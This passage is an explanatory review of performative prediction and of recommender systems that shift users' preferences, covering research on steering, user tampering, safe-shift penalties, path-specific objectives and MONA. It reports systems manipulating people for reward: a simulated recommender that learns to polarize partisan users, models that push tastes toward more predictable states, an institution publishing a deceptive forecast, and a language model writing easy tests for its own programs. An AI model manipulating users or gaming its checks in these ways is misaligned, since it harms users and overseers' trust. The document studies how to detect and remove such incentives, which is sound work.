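
Convergence does not mean that the model has left people as it found them. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimum with a biased coin, which Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell as a story about loans. Each applicant has a feature $X$, which is either +1 or −1. The bank forecasts a repayment probability of $\frac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is

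$$P(Y = 1 \mid X) = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X.$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference that exists without the forecast, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. In this example, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. When $\theta = 0$, the bank forecasts 0.5 for everyone. This has no effect on repayment, so the positive group repays with probability 0.60 and the negative group with probability 0.40.

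A bank that trains on these data forecasts 0.60 for the positive group. Once the bank uses that forecast, the group's true probability rises to 0.63. Retraining raises the forecast to 0.63 and the true probability to 0.639. With further retraining, both approach about 0.643. In general, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimum has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

If the true probability is $p$ and the bank forecasts $q$, its expected squared loss is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is and is largest at $p = 0.5$. The second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability. The loss is the same for both groups, and the table gives the figures for the positive one.

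| Model | Forecast | True probability | Unpredictability | Penalty for misreporting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimum | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The stable model's predictions match the true odds. The optimum predicts a chance of 0.75 for people in the positive group, whose actual chance is 0.675, and it has the lower loss because the exaggeration pushes their actual chance further from 0.5. A small enough exaggeration always lowers the loss here, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to it.

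The negative group, by contrast, becomes less likely to repay. The optimum gives these applicants a forecast of 0.25, which lowers their true chance of repaying to 0.325, compared with 0.40 if the bank had told everyone 0.5. As a result, between seven and eight more of every hundred fail to repay. The bank's loss falls by the same amount for these applicants as for those the bank helped.

### Training that rewards steering

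Any model's performative risk splits into two terms. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is a possible replacement, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}[\ell(z;\theta)] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}[\ell(z;\theta)]\Big).$$

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The second is the change in loss that comes from changing the data. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls reducing this second term steering. On the data that the bank's stable model produces, the optimum would have a loss of 0.2411, higher than the stable model's 0.2296. Deploying the optimum changes the applicants' behaviour, which lowers its loss by 0.0161, to 0.2250.

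Retraining works only on the first term. Like myopic training, it never connects a model with the later change in the data, so it does not reward steering. The stable model still moved the positive group from 0.60 to 0.643, but retraining gave it no reward for moving the group further.

Miller and colleagues argue that developers should minimize performative risk directly, and they have a strong case if the aim is low loss. In their example above, the performative risk is $(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta)\,\theta^2$. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, this is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. Retraining, the usual practice, converges to zero and so produces the worst model available. The best model is the one farthest from zero within the range the developer allows.

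Direct minimization is easiest when the performative risk is convex, because small improvements then lead to the overall minimum. Miller and colleagues proved that, under a further condition on how the data respond to blends of two models, the risk is convex whenever $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, half the limit for retraining. For some kinds of reaction, it can be convex however strong the feedback is. When it is convex, the developer can try slightly different models on people and keep the changes that lower the loss. A faster method first estimates the distribution map from such trials and then finds the best model for the estimate. Both methods give the developer information about how to move people, which the developer can use to lower the performative risk.

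Some institutions forecast outcomes because they want to change them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that forecast which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If such a model minimized performative risk with a loss based on accuracy, it could lower that risk by making at-risk students more certain to drop out. A designer can instead include graduation in the loss, so that the model's purpose is to steer students towards it. The designer then has to decide which outcomes are good for the students, which a loss based on accuracy doesn't address.

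In the coin example, the bank is penalized for exaggerating because it has to use the forecast it publishes. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study an institution that shows people one model and uses another. Their solution sets the published $\theta$ to its maximum of 1. With these numbers, that gives a loss of 0.09, but the bank would have to tell the positive group that their chance of repaying is 1.5. If the published figures must be valid probabilities, the bank does best by telling the positive group 1 and the other group 0. Their true chances become 0.75 and 0.25, which the bank privately forecasts. Its loss is then 0.1875, which is still lower than when it has to use the forecast it publishes.

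An institution might limit the gap between the two models for fear of being caught. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues conclude that self-imposed limits do not protect users well enough. Even a bank that closed the gap completely would only return to the ordinary optimum, where it publishes 0.75 for a group whose true chance is 0.675.

### How far a firm can move people

A forecaster can profit from steering only if people respond. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change that it could cause in people's data by its choice of model:

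$$P = \max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{\theta})\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $z_i$ is person $i$'s current data, $z_i^{\theta}$ is the data that person would have if the firm deployed the model with parameters $\theta$, and $d$ is the distance between the two. An investigator chooses what to measure, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video. The maximum is taken over every model the firm could deploy, so measuring the effect of just one gives a lower bound.

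Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm that only learns from past data has a performative risk at most $4L_zP$ above the optimum, where $P$ is the firm's performative power and $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering. In their model of people who adapt to a firm's decision rule, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, and better alternatives elsewhere reduce it. When two firms offer the same service and neither may run at a loss, each firm's power can fall to zero.

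Competition also affects which kind of model firms choose. When many firms share a population evenly, each has little influence alone, and their models approach one that would be stable for a monopoly. If they collude, they regain the monopoly's power and can choose the model that would be optimal for it.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power in online search. It started from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the outcome in 2024. The dispute was partly about how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

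The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results without Google's cooperation. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random, and showed the page. The options were the original page and six alternatives, which swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. The extension recorded which position the participant clicked but not what they had searched for. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625, almost all on Google, after dropping each person's first four days and any pages the extension could not handle reliably.

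Moving the top result down one place cut the share of searches in which people clicked it from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places cost it more than half. The researchers also looked at searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the total, so these estimates are less certain:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
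|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements and move the result down one place | 66% |

In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average, so each ordering was close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked these results by clicks, the clicks would support almost any order it was already using. The clicks still contained some information about quality. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

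Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited participants personally or by email, so their sample of users was not random. But the Commission's investigation had reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places. The experiment measured where people clicked, which can change while their interests stay the same. Other experiments, on social media feeds, have tested effects on people's views.

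### Learning from people who react

To learn how people will react to a model, a firm usually tests it on a sample first. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) show in *Performative Learning Theory* how such a test can mislead. A company might test a navigation model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the first drivers trust the model and behave as it forecasts, so it looks accurate, but after the release everyone else does the opposite of what it forecasts. Retraining on the first group then fits the model to reactions that the wider population does not share.

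Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on its sample. These limits loosen as a larger share of the sample reacts to the forecasts. They illustrated this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres there can use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. Within 14 days, 1,816 people (about 3%) had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a forecast and calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model's loss on the population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to about 0.30. Always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. Only 0.01 of the 0.30 came from the limited size of the sample, and the rest from the people who had changed.

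The 0.30 is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error could be much smaller. Rodemann and colleagues derive a practical rule from their bounds, which is to deploy the model fitted before anyone reacted and use the later data to estimate how strongly the population will respond. The usual practice is to retrain on the newest data.

Their version of the framework also makes the next data distribution depend on both the current one and the deployed model, so what a recommender did last year can affect what its users click today. In the original version, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. That may be reasonable for drivers choosing a route each morning, but a user who has acquired a taste may keep it after the recommender that caused it has changed.

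## A simulated recommender that moves its users' tastes

Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximize clicks does best by changing people's preferences so that they become more predictable. One blogger found this claim bold and surprising and asked for evidence in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). Russell and three co-authors, including Carroll and Dragan, later built a simulation in which the claim holds, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They gave simulated users tastes that carry over from one recommendation to the next, trained recommenders on these users, and tested a penalty for changing their tastes.

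### Tastes as directions on a circle

In the model, a user's tastes at step $t$ are a vector $u_t$, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the content. Every item is a vector $x$ of the same length. At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a selection of items, and the user picks one. The engagement from the chosen item $x_t$ is its match with the user's tastes:

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t.$$

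The simulation represents a user's tastes and each item as vectors of length 1 with two features, so each is a direction on a circle. The match between the tastes and an item is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a user's tastes point to 130° and the recommender shows items at 130°. Engagement is 1 per step. If the user's tastes move to 270° and the recommender switches to items at 270°, engagement is again 1 per step, even though the new items are worth $\cos 140° \approx -0.77$ by the original tastes. So if tastes at 270° are even slightly easier to satisfy, a recommender with a long enough horizon gains by moving the user there.

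Carroll and colleagues made them easier to satisfy. Their users pick items partly at random, following a standard formula from economics:

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P_s(x)\, e^{\beta\, u^\top x}.$$

Here $P_s(x)$ is the item's share of the slate $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks good matches. The researchers made $\beta$ depend on the user's tastes, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Given an even mix of all content, a user at 80° picks items with an average match of about 0.45, while a user at 270° averages about 0.86. All users start near 130°.

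Each simulated user has a hidden internal state made up of their tastes and what they expect to see next, and every slate updates it. Users overestimate whatever is common. After a slate with 60% of one kind of item and 40% of another, they expect 77% of future items to be the first kind. They then drift towards tastes that would make the expected feed more enjoyable, although their new tastes still depend mostly on their current ones. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

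### Forecasting tastes from past choices

A real platform can't observe tastes, but it has records of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to predict a probability distribution over a user's next tastes from such records. The choice formula converts this distribution into a prediction of which item the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded picks, so nobody has to specify how tastes change.

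The same network can forecast the effects of a recommender that the platform has not yet deployed. The new recommender produces a slate, the network simulates the user's pick, and both go into the history before the next step. Repeating this for many simulated users forecasts how their tastes will change.

The method requires the designer to know the choice formula in advance. Suppose a user picks news three times as often as music from a slate with equal amounts of each. The formula fits these picks equally well with $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1.10 between the two matches, or with $\beta = 4$ and a gap of 0.27. The designer cannot tell from the picks alone whether the user has a strong taste and chooses carelessly or has a mild taste and chooses carefully. Carroll and colleagues add that even under the right formula, different distributions of tastes can lead to the same picks.

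Khosrowi and Beck (2026) object more broadly, in *Like It or Not*, that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. If they are right, a network could predict every choice correctly and still reveal little about what is good for the user. Carroll and colleagues partly concede this, since what they call preferences only explain behaviour at a given moment and may miss what people want in the long term.

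Carroll and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories and tested it on 2,500 others. In this simulation, it predicted tastes nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of taste change. Using a moderately wrong formula for users' choices reduced accuracy only a little, though a worse formula reduced it more. The network also reproduced the drift of tastes under a random recommender, but this was a fairly easy test because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed a uniform mix of content 80% of the time. Few commercial platforms have records like that.

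### Safe shifts

Predicting how users' tastes will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name some changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change.

The paper uses two baselines. The first is the user's initial tastes, $u_0$, which amounts to trusting no change. The second is the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, termed natural preference shifts. Ideally, the second baseline would describe someone who could see and weigh all the available content, but nobody has data on such a person, so the paper uses random recommendations instead.

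The distance from a baseline is the difference in how well the chosen items match the two sets of tastes:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The user who moved from 130° to 270° and now sees items at 270° is at a distance of $1 - (-0.77) = 1.77$ per step from their initial tastes. This measure, $D$, can miss large changes. If a user's tastes turn by 120°, from 60° on one side of an item to 60° on the other, the item matches them as well as before and $D$ is zero.

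The penalty subtracts $\nu_1$ times the distance from the initial tastes and $\nu_2$ times the distance from the natural ones. Collecting terms gives a reward at each step of

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}.$$

Carroll and colleagues weighted the three terms equally ($\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$). A penalized recommender therefore does best with items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked after a random feed.

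The same scoring can be applied to the earlier two-item example, in which repeated showings of item B give the user a taste for it. A random recommender shows B about half the time, so the taste for B still grows, but more slowly. Over ten steps, the expected clicks are:

| Tastes used to score the items | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of clicking | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Initial | 6.0 | 4.0 |
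| Under random recommendations | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Sum | 18.0 | 17.7 |

B scores higher on clicks alone, but A scores higher when the penalty is included. The result is the same whether the user welcomes the new taste or regrets it. With a horizon of twelve steps, however, B scores higher even with the penalty, by about 22.0 to 21.6, because the random feed would by then have led the user to like B too.

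Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes, since no list of safe shifts is complete. They also warn that a recommender scored only on closeness to users' initial tastes would act to keep those tastes from changing. Neither baseline measures what tastes people want to have, which partly determines whether they welcome a change.

### What the penalty changed

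Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and calculated the scores from the true rules of taste change, which they call the oracle setting. The discount factor was 0.99 for long-horizon training and zero for myopic training. Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users' tastes to a single spot on the circle, while under a random feed they drifted towards the other peak. The myopic recommender pushed tastes the same way as the long-horizon one, but less strongly. Its training did not reward it for preparing for later steps, but each slate still changed what users expected and so shifted their tastes.

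| Match of chosen items, summed over a run | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| With initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The combined score is the sum of the other three rows, which are also the three terms in the penalized reward. Its rise shows that the training worked as intended, but isn't independent evidence that users were better off. The sum weights the terms equally, but engagement would have to count about 5.4 times as much as each of the other terms for the unpenalized recommender to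 have the higher combined score.

On a real platform, designers would have to train and score the recommender with the learned network. Training this way worked almost as well. The penalized long-horizon recommender had a combined score of 15.52 when scored on the users' true tastes, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one.

The network was less reliable for scoring. For the unpenalized recommender from the oracle setting, it estimated the match with natural tastes at 2.05, but the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked both penalized long-horizon recommenders above both unpenalized ones, although it reversed the order of the two penalized ones. Carroll and colleagues warn that estimates can become less accurate when a new recommender leads to histories unlike those in the training data. A recommender that changes tastes a lot is likely to produce such histories, so the estimates may be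 least accurate for the recommenders that most need checking.

The researchers also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes. The simulation shows that a penalty can restrain a recommender with this incentive, but not how common the incentive is on real platforms.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied the same problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, using a different rule for how opinions change. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to raise long-term engagement. They call it learnable if the recommender can influence users' preferences and would gain reward by doing so, which is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive.

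A recommender exploits user tampering if its learned policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition separates deliberate influence from side effects, but a difference in a single recommendation is enough to meet it. A recommender that had learned to avoid polarizing its users would also meet it.

This kind of tampering doesn't change the reward function. A click earns the same reward as before, but the user has become more likely to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that several remedies for reward function tampering therefore don't apply. Those remedies require that the hidden standard not affect the states the agent observes. A recommender doesn't meet this requirement, because it observes a record of clicks, which depends on the user's tastes.

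In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability of clicking an article of either other type. When the recommender shows partisan users articles from the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of how people react to opposing views on social media, and they acknowledge that it is greatly simplified.

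The recommender, trained with Q-learning, learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. It showed mostly centrist articles to the centrist, whose tastes it could not usefully change.

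For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It earned a similar reward. A designer could have avoided the deliberate polarization with little loss of reward, but repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

### The random feed as a baseline

A random recommender still influences people. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled Netflix viewing from the records of two million users. Like the network of Carroll and colleagues, their model converts each person's history into a current state of preference and simulates other recommenders. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, and that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user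 will watch it. A random feed would thus push people towards whatever the catalogue contains most of. Carroll and colleagues spread their simulated content evenly around the circle, but real catalogues are uneven.

Real records of random feeds are also scarce. KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, contains randomly chosen videos, but the app inserted them one at a time into ordinary feeds. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 13% of a video when it was inserted at random and 34% when it was recommended ordinarily. These data show how people react to an unexpected video, but not what they would come to like after weeks of only random videos.

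Many people would probably leave a feed that interested them so little. The users in Carroll and colleagues' simulation cannot leave, because they have to pick an item from every slate. The researchers suggest adding an option to pick nothing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model of users who consume less to limit the drift in their opinions. In the long run, the recommendations no longer directly affect those opinions.

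*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also uses a baseline but does not require it to be random. It proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from the path they would take under a reference policy, and holds that the right reference depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Where a designer can't observe preferences, it suggests comparing what people would do in a fixed situation. This avoids inferring tastes from choices, but someone still has to pick the reference policy. Other researchers try to remove the incentive to shift tastes instead of penalizing the shift.

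### Looking for the effect in real data

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed viewing histories donated by TikTok users and found that users like change and that their interests never converge. This is evidence against a general tendency for feeds to narrow people's interests to a single point, as happened in the simulation. But tastes can move a long way without converging, and the histories do not show what the same people would have watched under another feed.

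A lasting change in what people watch may not reflect a change in their tastes. A recommender that learns from a temporary change in someone's viewing may keep showing them different items after the cause of the change has gone. A network trained only on picks could wrongly infer a new taste from the resulting picks if its record of the slates shown were incomplete.

Some recent systems forecast how users will react to recommendations to steer those users. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control*. It predicts how alternative slates would change the mix of content a user goes on to consume, then picks a slate that moves the user towards a chosen target without losing too much engagement. They tested it on film ratings and the KuaiRand dataset, but acknowledge that such records do not show how a user would have changed after seeing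 a different slate, so they used a simulator to test repeated steering.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) also trains a model of users that responds to changes in their histories, then trains recommenders using the engagement this model predicts as a reward. This is much like Carroll and colleagues' training in simulation without the penalty.

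In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned real users to different feeds to measure shifts in political opinion. This design avoids having to predict how users would respond to slates they never saw. But it exposes people to a feed before anyone knows how it will affect them, a risk Carroll and colleagues hoped to reduce by forecasting such effects.

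## Training a recommender to ignore its influence on users

The safe-shift penalty lowers a recommender's score when it moves users' tastes away from a baseline. Another approach is to give it no credit for moving them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring a recommender on the clicks it would get if users' tastes developed as they would have under some default recommendation. The recommender may still change tastes, but doing so no longer raises its score. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, this removes the incentive, whereas myopic training only hides it.

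### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A subtle state is hard to write a reward for, and a manipulable one is easy to harm by deliberate influence. They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- Its possible values may have no defensible ranking, as with a person's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
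- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state includes the program that computes rewards, an agent that rewrites the program can also remove the punishment for rewriting it.
- The law may forbid the reward. An agent with a reward for moving the price of an asset might be manipulating a market.
- The designers may want the agent to keep out of the matter, much as a judge applies the law without considering the political consequences.

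Leaving a delicate state out of the reward does not protect it. In the two-item example, the reward counts only clicks, but a long-horizon recommender still gives the user a taste for item B because tastes affect clicks.

### Paths from action to score

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of the state an agent might benefit from influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a recommender. One node stands for the posts the recommender chooses, one for the user's opinions after reading them, and one for the clicks that make up its score. An arrow runs from posts to clicks because some posts are more appealing than others. Posts also affect clicks indirectly, through an arrow from posts to opinions and another from opinions to clicks.

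Everitt and colleagues give a formal definition of the instrumental control incentive, the incentive to influence a variable in order to raise the score. For a variable $X$ and an agent that has observed $o$, it is present if, for every optimal policy, some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's total score, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the score it would get if $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

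They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing forwards, runs from the decision through the variable to the score. One such path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change opinions. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but they carry no such incentive because the posts cannot change them. If the posts kept the user awake but tiredness had no effect on clicks, the recommender would have no such incentive to change the user's sleep either. The user would still be tired, because the criterion does not cover side effects. It also does not measure how strong an incentive is.

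If no directed path runs through the delicate state to an agent's score, Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent does not intend to influence that state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit from control. But it proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs through that outcome to the score, so removing the path rules out both intention and a control incentive.

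### Scoring actions as if tastes followed a default

Posts do affect opinions, and designers can't delete that arrow from the world. They can delete it from the calculation of the score. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, and a policy for the steps after it.
2. Work out how the delicate state would develop after the default. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. Score each candidate action $a$ as if the delicate state developed that way, while the rest of the state responds to $a$ as usual.

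Ordinary training searches for the action that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}(a, Z_a)\,]$, where $Z_a$ is the delicate state that the action would produce. A path-specific objective replaces this quantity with $\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a})\,]$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can take two paths to an ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If it knocks the person in by accident, though, its next decision starts with the person in the river, and it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility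 is often desirable because the agent responds to changes in its surroundings without trying to cause them.

In the two-item example, the user's tastes are the delicate state. If the default is to keep showing A, the click probability of B stays at 0.4. A then outscores B, as it did under the user's initial tastes, so the recommender shows A and gives up the 1.5 extra expected clicks it could have gained by changing those tastes.

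A random default causes a problem if the recommender plans all ten steps in advance. Random recommendations would raise the expected click probability of B to about 0.65 by the sixth step, so the highest-scoring plan shows A five times and then B five times. But by then the actual user has seen only A and would click B with probability 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this mismatch by restarting the forecast from the user's actual tastes at every decision. The forecast treats the item shown now as having no effect on later tastes, so the two items differ only in their chance of an immediate click. The recommender therefore shows A at every step, whichever default the designers choose.

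A myopic recommender would make the same choices in this example, because only taste carries over from one step to the next. Suppose we add an item C that has a click probability of 0.5 and also makes the user more likely to return, which adds an average of one click tomorrow. The myopic recommender still shows A, but the path-specific one shows C if its designers allow it to try to influence loyalty.

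Designers can forecast the default tastes in three ways. They can simulate a policy they trust, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled option. They can also use a simple rule for how tastes drift, or hold tastes fixed at their current values. With any of these methods, the forecast must not depend on the action they are scoring, because then the action's effect on tastes would influence its score again. Context swapping roughly resembles simulating a trusted policy, with the other copies of the environment supplying the default tastes.

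### Tastes that drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, using 20 copies of the environment and 2,000 training steps. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they assumed that a site may fairly build loyalty through good service.

The researchers changed the score that population-based training uses to decide which recommenders to copy. One version was based on users' initial interests, another on the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and a third assumed that each user's interest in their favourite topic grew a little at every step. A recommender therefore no longer scored better for making its users more predictable.

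Across 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the change in users' interests by the end of training, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy was similar, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

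The simulated users' interests still drifted under every version of the recommender. Even a random recommender moved them somewhat, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender moves their interests faster because it keeps showing them the same topics, whether or not it has any incentive to change those interests.

Removing a recommender's incentive to influence users is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they also note that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to be the content that would radicalize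 them. A single case like this is enough to show that a state is unstable, so showing that it is stable would require ruling out harm from every ordinary behaviour.

The two-item user isn't stable in this sense. If friends had already raised the user's click probability for B to 0.7, the path-specific recommender would show B, and two showings would raise the probability to 0.9. The objective would neither reward nor penalize the recommender for this increase. A designer who wants to limit the change itself needs something like the safe-shift penalty, and then has the problem of choosing which changes to allow.

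### Clicks that nobody can observe

A platform can show A to some users and B to others at random, then compare their later clicks. This measures the whole effect of the choice, including any change in taste. The path-specific score instead requires the later clicks of a user who saw B but whose tastes developed as if they had seen A, and no such user exists.

Experiments can identify these effects over a single step, but generally not over several, because a variable can affect the score both through the delicate state and by another route. For example, the time someone spends on a site today might affect tomorrow's clicks through habit, which the designers want to count, and through taste, which they don't. The calculation would have to give today's time two values at once, one that follows from B and one that follows from the default.

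Designers therefore need a causal model to simulate the missing case. They must also decide which variables to include, find a way to observe tastes, and make a moral choice about what counts as delicate. Forecast errors can make the score inaccurate, but they do not restore the incentive to influence users as long as the forecast does not depend on the recommender's actions.

Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later pointed out that developers usually train such a model on past clicks, which already reflect how people respond to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would predict different clicks and the recommender would choose different posts. The recommender then adapts to its influence on users, even though the proposal's original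 diagram has no path through their changed opinions.

In the two-item example, users who saw B ten times clicked it 75% of the time on average, because most of those clicks came after they had acquired a taste for it. A model that learned only this average would predict 0.75 for B and 0.6 for A. A recommender scored on those predictions would show B to every new user and give them the same taste. Everitt and colleagues had warned against including such effects in the model, and suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. That prediction is 0.4 for a new user shown B.

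*Discovering Agents* concludes that this kind of analysis is reliable only when the rules governing the variables outside the agent's decision do not depend on one another. A click predictor trained on people's reactions does not meet that condition.

### Replacing the agent's foresight with an overseer's

Path-specific training requires designers to say which parts of the state are delicate. MONA, which stopped a language model from writing easy tests for its own programs, does not. It removes every path from an action to later rewards, including the harmless ones, and asks an overseer to supply the missing foresight. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

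$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

In a blog post on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with the foresight of ordinary reinforcement learning, where training reinforces early actions that lead to high rewards later, even if no person understands why. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

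Item B might be a difficult composer whom the overseer thinks the user would come to love. If the overseer's approval were worth more than 0.2 clicks, the recommender would choose B over A at the first step. It would then be changing the user's taste because a person had decided that the change was good. Someone would again have to judge which tastes are worth encouraging, which path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

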